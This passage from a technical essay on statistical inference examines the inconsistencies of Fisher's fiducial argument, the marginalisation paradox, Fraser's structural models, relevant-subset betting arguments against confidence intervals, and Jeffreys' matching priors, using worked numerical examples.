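Now let a second, independent observation y arrive. One can form the fiducial distribution from x and update it on y, or start with y and update on x. One can also apply Fisher's formula once to the total s = x + y, which is sufficient for θ. All three calculations give a density proportional to

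θ³e^(−θs) · (c + 1/(1 + θ)) / (1 + θ)²,

but with different values of c. Starting from x gives c = 1 + x, starting from y gives c = 1 + y, and using the total gives c = (6 + 6s + s²)/(6 + 2s). For observations of 1 and 5 the results are:

| Calculation | c | Probability that θ is below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fiducial from 1, then update on 5 | 2 | 51.0% |
| Fiducial from 5, then update on 1 | 6 | 50.0% |
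| Fiducial from the total, 6 | 4.33 | 50.2% |

The differences are small, and a scientist might not care about them, but the order in which two independent observations arrive carries no information about θ, so a posterior never depends on it. Lindley proved more generally that if samples of every size have a single sufficient statistic, the fiducial argument is inconsistent unless the location condition holds.

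*Integrated organic inference (IOI)* (2020), which defends a modern version of the fiducial argument, replies that nobody can express what they knew before seeing the data with complete precision, so every school has to live with some inconsistency. That is a reasonable defence of a one-point discrepancy in practice, but a weaker defence of the principle, because the discrepancy in the table comes from applying an exact formula to an exactly specified model, not from anyone's vague judgment.

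Lindley drew a broader conclusion in an essay reposted as *the distinction between inference and decision* (2016). When data come in two parts, he argued, the conclusions from each part will be consistent with the conclusion from the whole only if Bayes' theorem connects them. He accepted that a coherent statistician therefore cannot "let the data 'speak for themselves'" and has to bring in a judgment about θ from outside the data.

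Fisher's first example, the correlation ρ, fails Lindley's test. Taraldsen and Lindqvist cite a proof by James Berger and Dongchu Sun that no prior on ρ gives Fisher's fiducial distribution as the posterior. Jeffreys' prior, which worked well for the 22 students, gives a posterior that is only close to Fisher's distribution.

### Several parameters, several answers

Fisher's formula gives a single fiducial distribution for a given statistic when there is one parameter, but when there are several, the distribution can depend on the choice of pivots, even if all of them use sufficient statistics.

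In 1955, J. G. Mauldon published an example about the variances and covariance of two normally distributed measurements, such as the students' marks in mechanics and vectors. We can build the pivots by starting with the spread of the mechanics marks and then considering how the vectors marks vary for a given mechanics mark. This gives a joint fiducial distribution for all three unknowns. Starting with vectors is equally legitimate but gives a different one. Each distribution agrees with a posterior, and the two priors differ by a factor equal to the ratio of the population variances.

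For the 22 students, the fiducial distribution for the variance of the vectors marks has a mean about 8% higher if the vectors test comes second. Neither the data nor the model gives a reason to put either test first. Dawid (2020) points out in *Fiducial inference then and now* that both orders do give the same fiducial distribution for the correlation, the one Fisher found in 1930.

Fisher responded by suggesting that a joint distribution should be built up one parameter at a time, "rigorously by a step by step process". Dempster (1963), in *Further Examples of Inconsistencies in the Fiducial Argument*, found this confusing because Mauldon's construction already seems to proceed step by step. Brillinger (1962), in *Examples Bearing on the Definition of Fiducial Probability with a Bibliography*, tried to turn the suggestion into a formal condition, which requires the density of two statistics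 to split into a factor involving only one of the parameters and a second factor for the remaining statistic. He found problems that meet this condition and still have more than one fiducial distribution. His examples treat the two parameters symmetrically, and he thought it natural to expect a symmetrical answer. Dempster then showed that working step by step can give inconsistent answers even for the mean and standard deviation of a single normal population.

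### Separating the noise from the parameter

In *The Functional-Model Basis of Fiducial Inference* (1982), Philip Dawid and Mervyn Stone tried to find out how far a general theory could go. They used functional models, in which an equation describes how the parameter θ and a random noise term E, with a known distribution, together produce the data X. For the instrument, the equation is X = θ + E. A functional model specifies more than a statistical model, which gives only the distribution of X for each θ.

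In the simplest case, exactly one value of θ fits each combination of an observation x and a noise value e. An instrument reading of 5 could have come from an error of 1 and a θ of 4, or an error of −3 and a θ of 8. The reading rules out no value of the error. The fiducial argument keeps the original distribution of E and solves the equation for θ.

Two readings do exclude some pairs of errors. If the instrument shows 5 and then 3, the first error must exceed the second by exactly 2, whatever θ is. The statistician should then condition on this fact by keeping only the pairs of errors with this difference and rescaling their probabilities. Each pair of errors has only one difference, so the differences that readings can reveal divide all pairs into groups that do not overlap. Dawid and Stone call a model with this property partitionable. For normal errors, conditioning on the difference gives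 the same fiducial distribution as Fisher's derivation from the sample mean, which is a sufficient statistic.

Now suppose θ is a mass and cannot be negative. A reading of −2 shows that the error was −2 or lower, and a reading of 1 would have shown that it was 1 or lower. These sets of possible errors overlap, since one contains the other, so the model is not partitionable. Cutting off the impossible errors and rescaling the rest would make the fiducial probabilities add up to 1 again. Dawid doubts that this step is justified, because conditioning depends on what else one might have learned.

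He illustrates the point with Mr Smith, who has two children and says, "One of them is a boy." The chance that both are boys depends on which question Smith was answering. It is 1/3 if he was asked whether he has a boy, and zero if he was asked how many boys he has.

### One event, two conditional distributions

A similar ambiguity affects the normal mean and standard deviation, even though each combination of data and noise fits exactly one pair of parameter values. Dempster found the example, and Dawid restates it as a functional model. The sample mean and standard deviation are x̄ = μ + σE₁ and s = σE₂, where E₁ and E₂ are independent noise terms with known distributions. Let ω = μ/σ be the true ratio of mean to standard deviation, and w = x̄/s the observed ratio. Then w = (ω + E₁)/E₂, so ω = wE₂ − E₁.

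Suppose that five readings have x̄ = 0 and s = 1, and that we then learn that ω = 0. We can find the distribution of σ in two ways. The first is to condition the joint fiducial distribution on ω = 0, which means conditioning the noise on −E₁ = 0. The second is to put ω = 0 into the model first and then condition on the observed ratio, which means conditioning the noise on E₁/E₂ = 0. Both equations hold exactly when E₁ is zero, yet the median of σ is 1.09 by the first method and 0.96 by the second.

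The event E₁ = 0 has probability zero, so one cannot condition on it by simple division. One has to condition on a narrow band around it and let the width shrink. If the band is defined by −E₁ being within 0.001 of zero, its width in E₁ is the same for every value of E₂. If it is defined by E₁/E₂ being within 0.001 of zero, it extends 0.001·E₂ on either side, so it is wider where E₂ is large. The second band therefore gives more weight to large values of E₂, and since σ = s/E₂, it makes smaller values of σ more probable. This difference in weight remains however narrow the bands become.

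Ordinary probability theory has the same ambiguity, known as the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. A Bayesian with a proper prior can resolve it here because the prior and the model together give one joint distribution for data and parameters, which determines the distribution of σ given the data and ω. The fiducial argument supplies a distribution for the noise but no such joint distribution. In this example, the second route matches the usual analysis for someone who knew from the start that the mean was zero. That may be a reason to prefer it, but the reason doesn't come from the fiducial argument itself.

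### The marginalisation paradox

Bayesians who use improper priors have a related problem. Dawid, Stone and James Zidek analysed it in 1973, and the simplest example comes from a 1972 paper by Stone and Dawid. Let X and Y be independent exponential waiting times with rates θφ and φ. The parameter of interest is θ, the ratio of the rates, and φ is a nuisance parameter. The ratio of the waiting times, Z = Y/X, has density θ/(θ + z)², which does not involve φ.

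Two Bayesians share a prior π(θ) for the ratio. The first also adopts a flat, improper prior for φ, uses both waiting times, and integrates φ out. The resulting posterior is proportional to

θπ(θ)/(θ + z)³.

It depends on the two times only through z. The second Bayesian therefore decides to skip the unnecessary work and apply Bayes' theorem to z alone. This gives

θπ(θ)/(θ + z)².

The powers differ, and no change of prior for θ will make the second formula agree with the first for every z.

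For example, take π(θ) = 1/(1 + θ)², a proper prior that favours neither event, and suppose that the two waiting times are equal, so z = 1. By symmetry, the probability that θ is below 1 should be 50%, which is what the second Bayesian gets. The first gets 69%, because the flat prior on φ treats the two rates unequally.

This could not happen with a proper prior for φ. If the posterior given both times depends only on their ratio z, averaging it over all pairs of times with that ratio must give the posterior given z alone. *On the proper treatment of improper distributions* (2017) traces the paradox to this averaging step. With the flat prior on φ, the total weight of all pairs with a given ratio is infinite, so the average is undefined.

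Changing the prior on φ to 1/φ removes the conflict in this example, but a prior of this invariant type does not always help. For a normal sample, the prior 1/σ on μ and σ reproduces the joint fiducial distribution, and the resulting posterior for the ratio μ/σ depends on the data only through x̄/s. The distribution of x̄/s depends only on μ/σ, so this is a one-parameter problem. It is not a location problem, so by Lindley's theorem no prior on μ/σ gives that posterior. The same is true of Fisher's correlation when it is derived from Mauldon's joint distribution.

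Strictly as a fiducial argument, the calculation for μ/σ is consistent. Reducing the joint fiducial distribution and starting from x̄/s give the same result, and Dawid counts this in its favour. The conflict appears when one also wants the result to be a posterior based on x̄/s. (Consistency of this kind holds only for some functions of the parameters. Sums of squares, for example, can lose their coverage badly, as a later section explains.)

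Researchers still disagree about how serious the paradox is. *The marginalization paradox and the formal Bayes' law* (2007) stresses that it arises in ordinary statistical problems, which were not contrived to produce it. Others, including the physicist Edwin Jaynes, doubted that it had much general significance. In *Paradox, simple inconsistency, or serious pathology?*, Stone, Dawid and Zidek reminded their critics that the 1972 paper had not used the word "paradox" and had called the phenomenon a "serious pathology". The diagnosis by averaging supports a middle position. The first Bayesian's arithmetic is correct, but the resulting posterior lacks a property that makes posteriors from proper priors trustworthy, and nothing in the formula reveals this.

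### The premise that the data are irrelevant

All these difficulties come from the step Neyman rejected, in which the error keeps its distribution after the reading is known. This step assumes that the reading is irrelevant to the error, which does not follow from the model. In a 1941 paper that Zabell quotes, Fisher came close to admitting this when he granted that Jeffreys "may be right" to think that Student's method needs a new postulate.

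The philosopher Ian Hacking tried to make the postulate precise in *Logic of Statistical Inference* (1965). He required that the likelihood, written as a function of the pivot instead of the parameter, be the same whatever the data, apart from a constant factor. If so, every observation gives the same relative support to the different values of the pivot.

For the exponential waiting time, the pivot is v = x/θ. Rewriting the likelihood (1/θ)e^(−x/θ) in terms of v gives (1/x) · ve^(−v), where x appears only in the constant factor, so the condition holds. In Lindley's counterexample, the pivot is F(x; θ). The likelihood is highest where the pivot is about 0.63 for very small observations and about 0.59 for very large ones. The observation therefore carries some information about the pivot, which the fiducial argument ignores. According to Dawid's review, Hacking showed that with one parameter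 his condition holds only for location models and transformations of them, the same cases that Lindley had found.

Even then, the premise depends on the statistician's prior opinion about θ. Suppose the instrument shows 5 and the prior for θ is normal around 0 with standard deviation 1. The posterior is centred on 2.5, so the statistician now expects an error of about 2.5 instead of 0, which makes the reading highly relevant to the error. If the prior's standard deviation is 100 instead, the expected error is 0.0005, and the distribution of the error hardly changes. So the premise is a good approximation when prior opinion is nearly flat over a range much wider than the likely error, and a bad one when prior opinion is sharp enough to make some readings surprising. Fisher required that there be no prior knowledge of θ to exclude the bad cases. He did not regard this as assuming a flat prior,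 though in a location model the two give identical numbers.

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld showed a problem with the premise in 1979, using the example of a hollow cube. Suppose one instrument measures the cube's edge length and another measures its volume, both with normal error and both precise enough that impossible negative values hardly matter. Each measurement on its own is a location problem, so it seems natural to treat each reading as irrelevant to its error. But this amounts to a flat prior on the length for the first instrument and a flat prior on the volume for the second. These priors differ because the volume is the cube of the length.

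Starting with a fiducial distribution from the length and updating on the volume therefore gives a different result from using the measurements in the opposite order. Suppose the readings are 10 cm, with a standard error of 1 cm, and 1,000 cm³, with a standard error of 300 cm³. Starting with the volume then makes the estimated length about 0.1 cm larger. Ignorance about the cube cannot justify both judgments of irrelevance. Defending the premise requires a reason to apply it to one scale rather than the other.

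### Fraser's structural models

Donald Fraser, a statistician at the University of Toronto, looked for that reason in how the data arise. In the structural models he developed in the 1960s, the parameter is a transformation that acts on the noise. For the instrument, θ shifts the error along the scale. For a normal sample with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ, the parameter stretches the errors by σ and shifts them by μ. These transformations form a group, meaning that applying two in succession gives another of the same kind and each has an inverse that undoes it.

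The group determines what the data reveal about the noise. A shift changes every reading by the same amount, so it leaves the differences between readings alone. Those differences belong to the errors, and the statistician conditions on them. This gives a single answer even for models without a sufficient statistic. Suppose several readings have errors with a density g that is not normal. Pivots based on the mean and on the median generally lead to different fiducial distributions if one ignores the differences. Once one conditions on them, both pivots give the density proportional to

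g(x₁ − θ) · g(x₂ − θ) · … · g(xₙ − θ),

which is also the posterior from a flat prior. Fraser proved in 1961 that this agreement holds generally. In a suitable group model, the fiducial distribution is the posterior from a particular prior that the group itself determines (a later section takes up such priors). New observations from the same structural model therefore cause no conflict over their order, and intervals based on the pivot have exact coverage.

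The fiducial distribution is also useful to frequentists because it determines the best of the rules that respect the group, such as estimates that rise by 10 when every reading rises by 10. Taraldsen and Lindqvist (2013) prove this in *Fiducial Theory and Optimal Inference* for measures of error that also respect the group.

A fiducial distribution can agree with Bayes' theorem without strong group structure, as Brillinger showed with a two-parameter example that is also a posterior. Group structure doesn't remove every difficulty either. The normal model has it, but the ratio μ/σ still produces the marginalisation paradox, and Dawid, Stone and Zidek concluded that a particular application of Fraser's theory was "intrinsically paradoxical under marginalization". Conditioning on that ratio also remains ambiguous.

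The statistician also has to choose the group. Mauldon's two answers come from two different groups, both of which fit the same distribution for the students' marks. Fraser replied that the group is part of the problem's description, so two structural models with the same distribution for the data describe different problems and may have different answers. His reply is convincing when a known physical process produces the errors, as with the instrument, but less so for marks in mechanics and vectors, where there is no clear reason to put either test first. Taraldsen and Lindqvist compare choosing a fiducial model to choosing a prior. Jan Hannig, whose later revival of the fiducial argument has its own section, accepts that there is a choice and uses coverage to guide it.

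## Whether a confidence level can serve as a betting rate

Fisher's last defence of the fiducial argument depended on the claim that nobody can recognise a relevant subset, a group of cases that includes the one at hand but has a different frequency. Other statisticians turned this claim into a betting game that also tests confidence intervals. Suppose a statistician has seen the data and is 95% sure that a particular 95% interval contains θ. The statistician should then be willing to buy or sell, for 95 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the interval contains θ. The test is whether an opponent with the same data can profit from this.

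### Bets placed after the data

In 1931 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti published the standard betting test of coherence. Someone's quoted prices pass if no opponent can combine bets at those prices into a certain profit. A confidence level passes this test. For a 95% interval, the statistician quotes 95 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the interval contains the true value, and 5 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it doesn't. The two prices add up to a dollar, so no opponent can be sure of a profit on this one occasion.

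A stricter test also considers the prices that the statistician would have quoted for other data. David Freedman and Roger Purves analysed such a game in 1969. A master of ceremonies chooses θ, generates data from the model, and shows the data to a bookmaker and a gambler. The bookmaker quotes prices for statements about θ, the gambler places bets, and the master of ceremonies reveals θ. The gambler succeeds if he finds a strategy whose average profit is positive at every value of θ, even if it loses in some rounds. Eaton and Freedman write in *Dutch book against some 'objective' priors* that some people see this as a small change to de Finetti's rules and others as "a major – and subversive – idea". The change means that a belief based on the observed data can be faulted because of average results that include data that never occurred.

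Robert Buehler had already proposed a game of this kind for confidence intervals in 1959. Cousins (2011), in *Negatively Biased Relevant Subsets Induced by the Most-Powerful One-Sided Upper Confidence Limits*, explains it with two players, Peter and Paula. Peter reports an interval with confidence level γ after each experiment. Paula decides in advance which data sets she will bet on. When she bets that the interval contains θ, she risks γ to win 1 − γ, and when she bets that it doesn't, she risks 1 − γ to win γ. If she makes the same bet after every experiment, she breaks even in the long run, because the interval's coverage is γ. To do better, she needs a set of possible data in which the coverage is above γ for every θ, or below γ for every θ. Buehler called such a set relevant if the coverage differs from γ by at least a fixed amount, and semirelevant if the difference can shrink towards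 zero for some values of θ.

Cousins, a particle physicist, applies the game to the earlier instrument example, in which θ is a mass and cannot be negative. From a reading x, Peter reports with 95% confidence that θ is at most x + 1.645. When x is below −1.645, this limit is negative, so Paula bets against it and wins every time. She also has an advantage at less extreme readings. Among readings below 0, at most 90% of Peter's limits are correct, whatever θ is. Among readings below 0.7, at most 93.4% are correct, or odds of 14 to 1, but Peter offers 19 to 1.

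Physicists have sometimes raised impossible limits of this kind to zero. Peter's limit is then always correct if θ is exactly 0, so Paula no longer wins at every θ, and the relevant subsets formally disappear. Cousins doubts that this cures the problem, and Paula still wins with the same bets at every positive θ.

### The distance between two observations

Suppose two observations come from a uniform distribution on an interval of length 1 centred on θ. Each observation is equally likely to fall above or below θ, so half the time the two fall on opposite sides. The interval from the smaller observation to the larger is therefore a 50% confidence interval for θ.

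Let r be the distance between the observations. Neither can be more than 1/2 away from θ, so two observations on the same side of θ are at most 1/2 apart. If r is greater than 1/2, the interval is certain to contain θ.

If r is less than 1/2, the smaller observation is equally likely to be anywhere from θ − 1/2 to θ + 1/2 − r, a stretch of length 1 − r. The interval contains θ only if the smaller observation lies between θ − r and θ, a stretch of length r. The probability that the interval contains θ, given r, is therefore r/(1 − r).

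This probability is 1/2 when r is 1/3. Paula can bet on the interval when r is larger than 1/3 and against it when r is smaller. At Peter's even odds, she wins five bets out of six, whatever θ is. The observations 0.99 and 1.01 leave every θ from 0.51 to 1.49 possible, and the interval between them has a 2% chance of containing θ. The observations 0.51 and 1.49 confine θ to the range from 0.99 to 1.01, so the interval between them must contain it. Someone who sees either pair should not be 50% sure that the interval contains θ.

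In *Conditional Inference from Confidence Sets*, Casella recounts an even more extreme example by Debabrata Basu. The parameter θ lies between 0 and 1, and the only data are a number X drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 that has nothing to do with θ. The statistician reports that θ is in some fixed set B if X is below 0.05, that θ is outside B if X is above 0.95, and otherwise only that θ is between 0 and 1. These reports have exactly 95% coverage. The uninformative report is always true and is made 90% of the time. The other two are each made 5% of the time, and exactly one of them is true. But the informative reports are right only half the time, so 95% coverage alone does not justify 95% belief.

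### Two observations from a normal population

Fisher could have dismissed both examples, because Basu's data are irrelevant and the interval in the uniform example ignores information in r. Fisher's own example, Student's t, uses sufficient statistics and has neither fault.

With two observations from a normal population, the 50% interval from Student's t is again the interval between the observations. In 1963 Buehler and A. P. Feddersen considered the samples in which the distance from the sample mean to zero is less than a certain multiple of the distance between the observations. Brown (1967) reports in *The Conditional Level of Student's t Test* that they proved the interval contains the population mean in at least 51.8% of these samples, whatever the population's mean and standard deviation are.

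Brown showed that the true discrepancy can be much larger. If m is within 1 + √2 (about 2.41) times h of zero, the coverage is at least two thirds. The observations 1 and 5, for example, have m = 3 and h = 2, so they belong to this subset. Brown also proved that such subsets exist for Student's t at every confidence level and every sample size of two or more.

Two extreme cases show why coverage is higher in the subset. If μ is zero, the subset selects samples whose mean is close to μ compared with their spread. If μ is far from zero, a sample usually qualifies only if its spread is unusually large, which makes the interval wide.

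This refutes Fisher's justification because Paula uses only m and h, the statistics that Fisher said were sufficient, and needs no prior knowledge of μ. By his own rule, the probability that μ lies between 1 and 5 cannot be 50%. But the rule doesn't supply another figure, because the coverage within the subset depends on μ/σ. Paula's choice of zero is also arbitrary. She could measure m from any other number she picks before seeing the data, and the observations 1 and 5 would fall inside some of the resulting subsets and outside others. Buehler noted that overlapping subsets can have biases that differ in size and even in direction.

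Fraser, whose structural models appeared in the previous section, defended the usual figures in *Confidence, Posterior Probability, and the Buehler Example* (1977). He objected to how statisticians had assessed betting strategies and proposed a "balanced" assessment, under which Paula's strategy faces large losses. This may help someone who wants to keep 50% as a betting rate, but it doesn't restore Fisher's argument, which required that no such subset exist. The coverage figures are the same however one scores the bets.

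Student's t at least errs on the conservative side. Robinson (1976) proved that it has no negatively biased relevant subset, so Paula can gain a fixed advantage only by betting that the interval contains μ.

### Conditioning on ancillary statistics

In the uniform example, Peter can fix the problem by calculating coverage only over samples with the r he observed. The distribution of r is the same for every θ, so r is an ancillary statistic, the kind Fisher had hoped to rely on, and it shows how precise the two observations are. Given r, the midpoint of the observations is uniformly distributed within (1 − r)/2 of θ, so the midpoint plus or minus (1 − r)/4 contains θ half the time for every r. The new interval is wider for the less informative pair, running from 0.755 to 1.245 for 0.99 and 1.01, and from 0.995 to 1.005 for 0.51 and 1.49.

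Peter could also keep the old interval but report his confidence in it as r/(1 − r), or as 1 if r is above 1/2. This number averages exactly 50% over repeated samples, matching the interval's coverage, and Paula gains no advantage from knowing r. Casella recommends reports of this general kind, in which the stated confidence depends on the data.

In another standard example, which David Cox published in 1958, a statistician uses one of two instruments, chosen at random, whose errors have standard deviations of 1 and 3. If she always reports the reading plus or minus 3.85, she has 90% coverage overall, but nearly 100% with the more precise instrument and only 80% with the other. The choice of instrument is ancillary, and few people would average over an instrument they know they didn't use.

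Conditioning cannot always help. The non-negative mass example has only one reading and no ancillary statistic to condition on, and Paula still wins. Other problems have several ancillary statistics that give different conditional coverage, and no single ancillary statistic combines them. The theory does not determine which one Peter should use.

Basu found that conditioning can also go too far. Suppose a single observation y is uniform between θ and θ + 1. Its fractional part is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever θ is, so it is ancillary. If y is 1.9, conditioning on the fractional part means considering only values that end in .9. For any given θ, only one such value lies between θ and θ + 1, so θ determines y. The interval from y − 0.9 to y has 90% coverage overall, but its conditional coverage is either 0 or 1, depending on θ.

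A subset can satisfy Buehler's definition and still be a poor basis for inference. *Coverage Is Not Ordering* (2026) studies measurements with correlated errors and uses an ancillary statistic, H, to measure how much the measurements disagree. Selecting samples with a large H is natural and changes the coverage. But the subset that appears to meet Buehler's condition combines extremely small and very large values of H. This is a less natural set to condition on, so the paper treats it only as supporting evidence.

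### Winning strategies and priors

In *Conditional Properties of Statistical Procedures* (1979), G. K. Robinson gave a systematic set of definitions for such problems. Casella describes the framework in terms of a function k(x) between −1 and 1, which we can think of as the number of dollar tickets that Paula buys when the data are x. A negative number means that she sells. Let I be 1 if the interval contains θ and 0 if it doesn't. The strategy is relevant if there is some ε greater than zero such that, for every θ,

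E[(I − γ) · k(X)] ≥ ε · E|k(X)|,

where E is the average over repeated samples. In words, Paula's average profit is at least ε per ticket traded. If the inequality holds only with ε = 0, the strategy is semirelevant. Buehler's subsets are the strategies in which Paula trades either one ticket or none. The results for some of the intervals discussed so far are:

| Interval and price | Betting that it contains θ | Betting that it does not |
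|---|---|---|
| Posterior interval from a proper prior, at its posterior probability | No advantage at every θ | No advantage at every θ |
| Normal reading x ± 1.645, at 90% | No advantage at every θ | No advantage at every θ |
| Student's t, at its confidence level | Fixed advantage | Advantage that can shrink to zero |
| Interval between two uniform observations, at 50% | Fixed advantage | Fixed advantage |

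Robinson concluded that banning all semirelevant strategies would be too strict, since it would rule out Student's t, but that banning relevant strategies against the interval was about right. This standard is sensible for error control, because an interval that covers too often does little harm. It is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know how much to believe, because a price of 50 cents for a ticket worth at least 67 cents is still wrong, even if cautious.

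The first row of the table follows from a result David Wallace proved in 1959. If Peter's prices are posterior probabilities from a proper prior, Paula's profit from any strategy averages zero over that prior, so it cannot be positive at every θ. This protects Peter, but according to Casella, intervals from proper priors generally cannot guarantee their stated coverage at every θ.

Improper priors, such as a flat prior on the whole line, often do give exact coverage. Wallace's argument doesn't apply to them, because an average over an infinite total is undefined. Heath and Sudderth (1976), in *On Finitely Additive Priors, Coherence, and Extended Admissibility*, established when such priors are safe in the game with the master of ceremonies by proving that the bookmaker's prices are coherent if and only if they agree with some finitely additive prior. A finitely additive prior has total probability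 1 but need not obey the usual rule for adding the probabilities of infinitely many separate pieces. It can, for example, give probability zero to every bounded stretch of the line. One such prior yields the usual posterior for a normal reading, and another yields Student's t.

So Student's t is coherent by this standard, although Paula has a fixed advantage per ticket against it. The two results are compatible because Heath and Sudderth measure the gambler's profit per round, including rounds without a bet. If μ is ten standard deviations from zero, fewer than one in ten million samples of size two fall in Brown's subset, so Paula would almost never trade, even though she would make a good profit on each ticket.

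Not every improper prior is safe. A prior proportional to e^θ for the normal reading gives a posterior centred on x + 1, and its 90% interval, x + 1 ± 1.645, contains θ only 74% of the time, so Paula can profit on average by betting against it every time. Nobody would choose this prior to represent ignorance, but some priors that look neutral fail in the same way.

Mervyn Stone gave an example in 1976. A walker moves north, south, east or west, one block at a time, laying a thread behind and winding it back in whenever a step retraces the last block. Let θ be the thread's path at some point, and x its path after one more step in a random direction. Only one direction in four can retrace the last block, so the thread gets longer with a probability of at least 75%, whatever θ is. Given x, there are four possible values of θ, one shorter than x and three longer. A prior that gives every path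 equal weight makes the four equally probable, so the probability that the thread got longer is 25%. At that rate, a gambler can buy a ticket for 25 cents that pays $1 if the thread got longer, and will win at least three quarters of the time. Stone called this kind of conflict strong inconsistency.

Heath and Sudderth's result for flat priors suggests why this flat prior fails. The result requires approximating the prior by spreading probability evenly over a large region whose edge is negligible. This is easy on a line, because the ends of a long range are a tiny part of it. But about two thirds of the paths with at most N blocks have exactly N, so most of the region is edge, however large N is.

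Eaton and Freedman found strong inconsistency in a prior that statisticians use in practice, Jeffreys' prior for the covariance matrix of several normal measurements. Suppose a statistician has three observations of a pair of measurements whose means are known to be zero. The statistician adds the squares of the three past values of the first measurement and takes the square root. The next value will exceed this number in absolute value in 18% of repetitions, whatever the covariance matrix is. With Jeffreys' prior, the predicted probability is 29%, whatever the data are. A gambler who sells the statistician tickets for 29 cents, each paying a dollar if the event occurs, makes an average profit of 11 cents per ticket.

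### Three defences of confidence as belief

In 1977, G. N. Wilkinson was prepared to give up coherence. He argued that inferential probabilities need not obey all the usual rules, so statisticians should not expect to combine them freely. This deals with contradictions that arise when someone derives one fiducial probability from others, but it doesn't rule out any of Paula's bets, because she bets on one interval at a time. A non-coherent probability of 50% for the uniform interval is still a bad betting rate when r is 0.1. Someone who follows Wilkinson should therefore not treat these probabilities as betting rates.

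Tore Schweder and Nils Hjort have argued that confidence is an epistemic probability, meaning a degree of belief suitable for science. Their formal definition in Hjort and Schweder (2017), *Confidence Distributions and Related Themes*, requires only that the intervals have their stated coverage at every level. This protects against an opponent who always bets the same way, but not against one who looks at the data first. Pawitan, Lee and Lee (2021) raise this objection in *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets*, though they sympathise with Schweder's aim.

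Pawitan and his co-authors propose a stricter condition. They call confidence epistemic if an opponent cannot use a betting market to make a risk-free profit from someone who bets at that rate. For example, if someone quotes 10 cents for a ticket on a candidate when the market price is 25 cents, an opponent can buy the ticket, resell it in the market, and make 15 cents without risk. They assume that the market's traders are well informed and use every relevant feature of the data. In the uniform example with r = 0.1, the market price of the interval would be about 11 cents. An opponent could buy a ticket in the market and sell it to Peter for 50 cents, making a guaranteed profit from a single data set.

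The proposed method for finding a safe price starts with a confidence distribution based on one statistic. Dividing its density by the likelihood from that statistic gives an "implied prior", which is then multiplied by the likelihood from all the data. In the uniform example, one observation gives a flat implied prior. With both observations, the confidence spreads evenly over the values of θ that remain possible, and the interval's confidence is r/(1 − r), the correct conditional coverage. In a normal model whose standard deviation equals its mean θ, the implied prior is 1/θ. In 100 simulated data sets of five observations each, the resulting confidence agreed with the exact probability given the ancillary statistic, while a flat prior gave different answers.

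Pawitan and colleagues' main theorem is meant to show that confidence calculated this way leaves no relevant subsets, but the proof has a gap. It divides a relevant subset into small pieces and assumes that at least one piece is also relevant, although the piece with the required coverage can differ from one θ to another. They also extend the theorem to arbitrary priors that satisfy mild conditions, and in that form it is false. The prior e^θ satisfies the conditions, but its 90% intervals have 74% coverage. This counterexample doesn't apply to their narrower claim about exact confidence intervals based on a sufficient statistic. Robinson's results confirm that claim for intervals such as x ± 1.645, but the theorem's proof does not establish it in general.

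The argument also depends heavily on its assumption about the market. Suppose θ has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the instrument shows 3. The 90% confidence interval runs from 1.355 to 4.645, and its posterior probability is 58%. By Wallace's result, Paula has no winning strategy against someone who quotes such posterior probabilities. Pawitan and colleagues would say that an opponent could still buy the bet from this person at 58 cents and sell it in the market at 90. This works if the market price is 90 cents, but traders who shared the prior would not pay that much. The argument therefore supports using confidence as a betting rate only among people who agree that they have no prior information.

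Even then, the theorem does not cover Student's t interval for μ. It applies to one parameter, or to bounded regions for several, whereas the t interval allows σ to take any positive value. The authors acknowledge that their theorem cannot guarantee the interval's epistemic status, and cite Buehler and Feddersen's subset as the reason for caution.

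## Choosing or estimating a prior so that Bayesian intervals keep their stated error rate

Posterior probabilities from a proper prior are safe betting rates, but the intervals they produce may have the wrong coverage. A statistician without genuine prior information can choose a prior for its effect on coverage. A matching prior is one whose posterior intervals have their stated coverage, exactly or nearly, at every value of the parameter.

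### Jeffreys' prior

Harold Jeffreys was looking for something else, a rule that gives the same answer on every scale. His rule uses the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the likelihood distinguishes a value of θ from its neighbours. For a single observation X with density f(x | θ), it is

I(θ) = −E[∂² log f(X | θ) / ∂θ²],

where E is the average over data generated with parameter θ. Jeffreys' prior is proportional to √I(θ).

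Jeffreys' rule gives the same prior whichever scale is used for the parameter. On another scale φ, the information is I(θ) · (dθ/dφ)², so the rule gives √I(θ) · |dθ/dφ|. Converting the original prior √I(θ) from θ to φ gives the same result, because the conversion multiplies any probability density by |dθ/dφ|. For an exponential waiting time with mean θ, the information is 1/θ² and the prior is 1/θ. Applying the rule to the rate λ = 1/θ gives 1/λ, which is the same prior. A flat prior on θ, by contrast, becomes 1/λ² on the rate.

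Ghosh (2011), in *Objective Priors*, gives an intuitive reason why Jeffreys' prior also helps with coverage. With n observations, the maximum likelihood estimate of θ is approximately normal around the true θ, with variance 1/(nI(θ)). This variance usually changes with θ, but it is 1/n everywhere on the scale φ defined by dφ/dθ = √I(θ). On that scale the problem is nearly a location problem, for which a flat prior gives exact coverage, and a flat prior on φ is equivalent to Jeffreys' prior on θ.

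B. L. Welch and H. W. Peers worked out in 1963 how good the approximation is. With most smooth priors, the coverage of a one-sided posterior limit has an error of order 1/√n, so quadrupling the sample halves the error. For a single parameter, only Jeffreys' prior reduces the error to order 1/n, so that quadrupling the sample divides it by four.

The exponential model shows both rates. A flat prior on the mean gives the following coverage:

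| Observations | 95% lower limit | 95% upper limit | 90% interval between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.0% | 97.8% | 88.8% |
| 40 | 93.2% | 96.5% | 89.7% |

The one-sided errors fall by about half. They have opposite signs, so they largely cancel in the two-sided interval, whose error falls from 1.2 percentage points to 0.3. The theory concentrates on one-sided limits because this cancellation can hide the effect of the prior. Jeffreys' prior gives exactly 95% coverage for each one-sided limit and 90% for the two-sided interval here, because log θ is a location parameter.

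The theorem assumes continuous data. *Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter* (2009) warns that it needs care with counts, because the coverage of the intervals then jumps up and down as the parameter changes. Jeffreys' prior sometimes achieves the next order of accuracy, an error of order 1/n^(3/2), but Ghosh shows that no prior does so for the correlation between two normal measurements with known means and variances.

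### Exact matching from shifts and stretches

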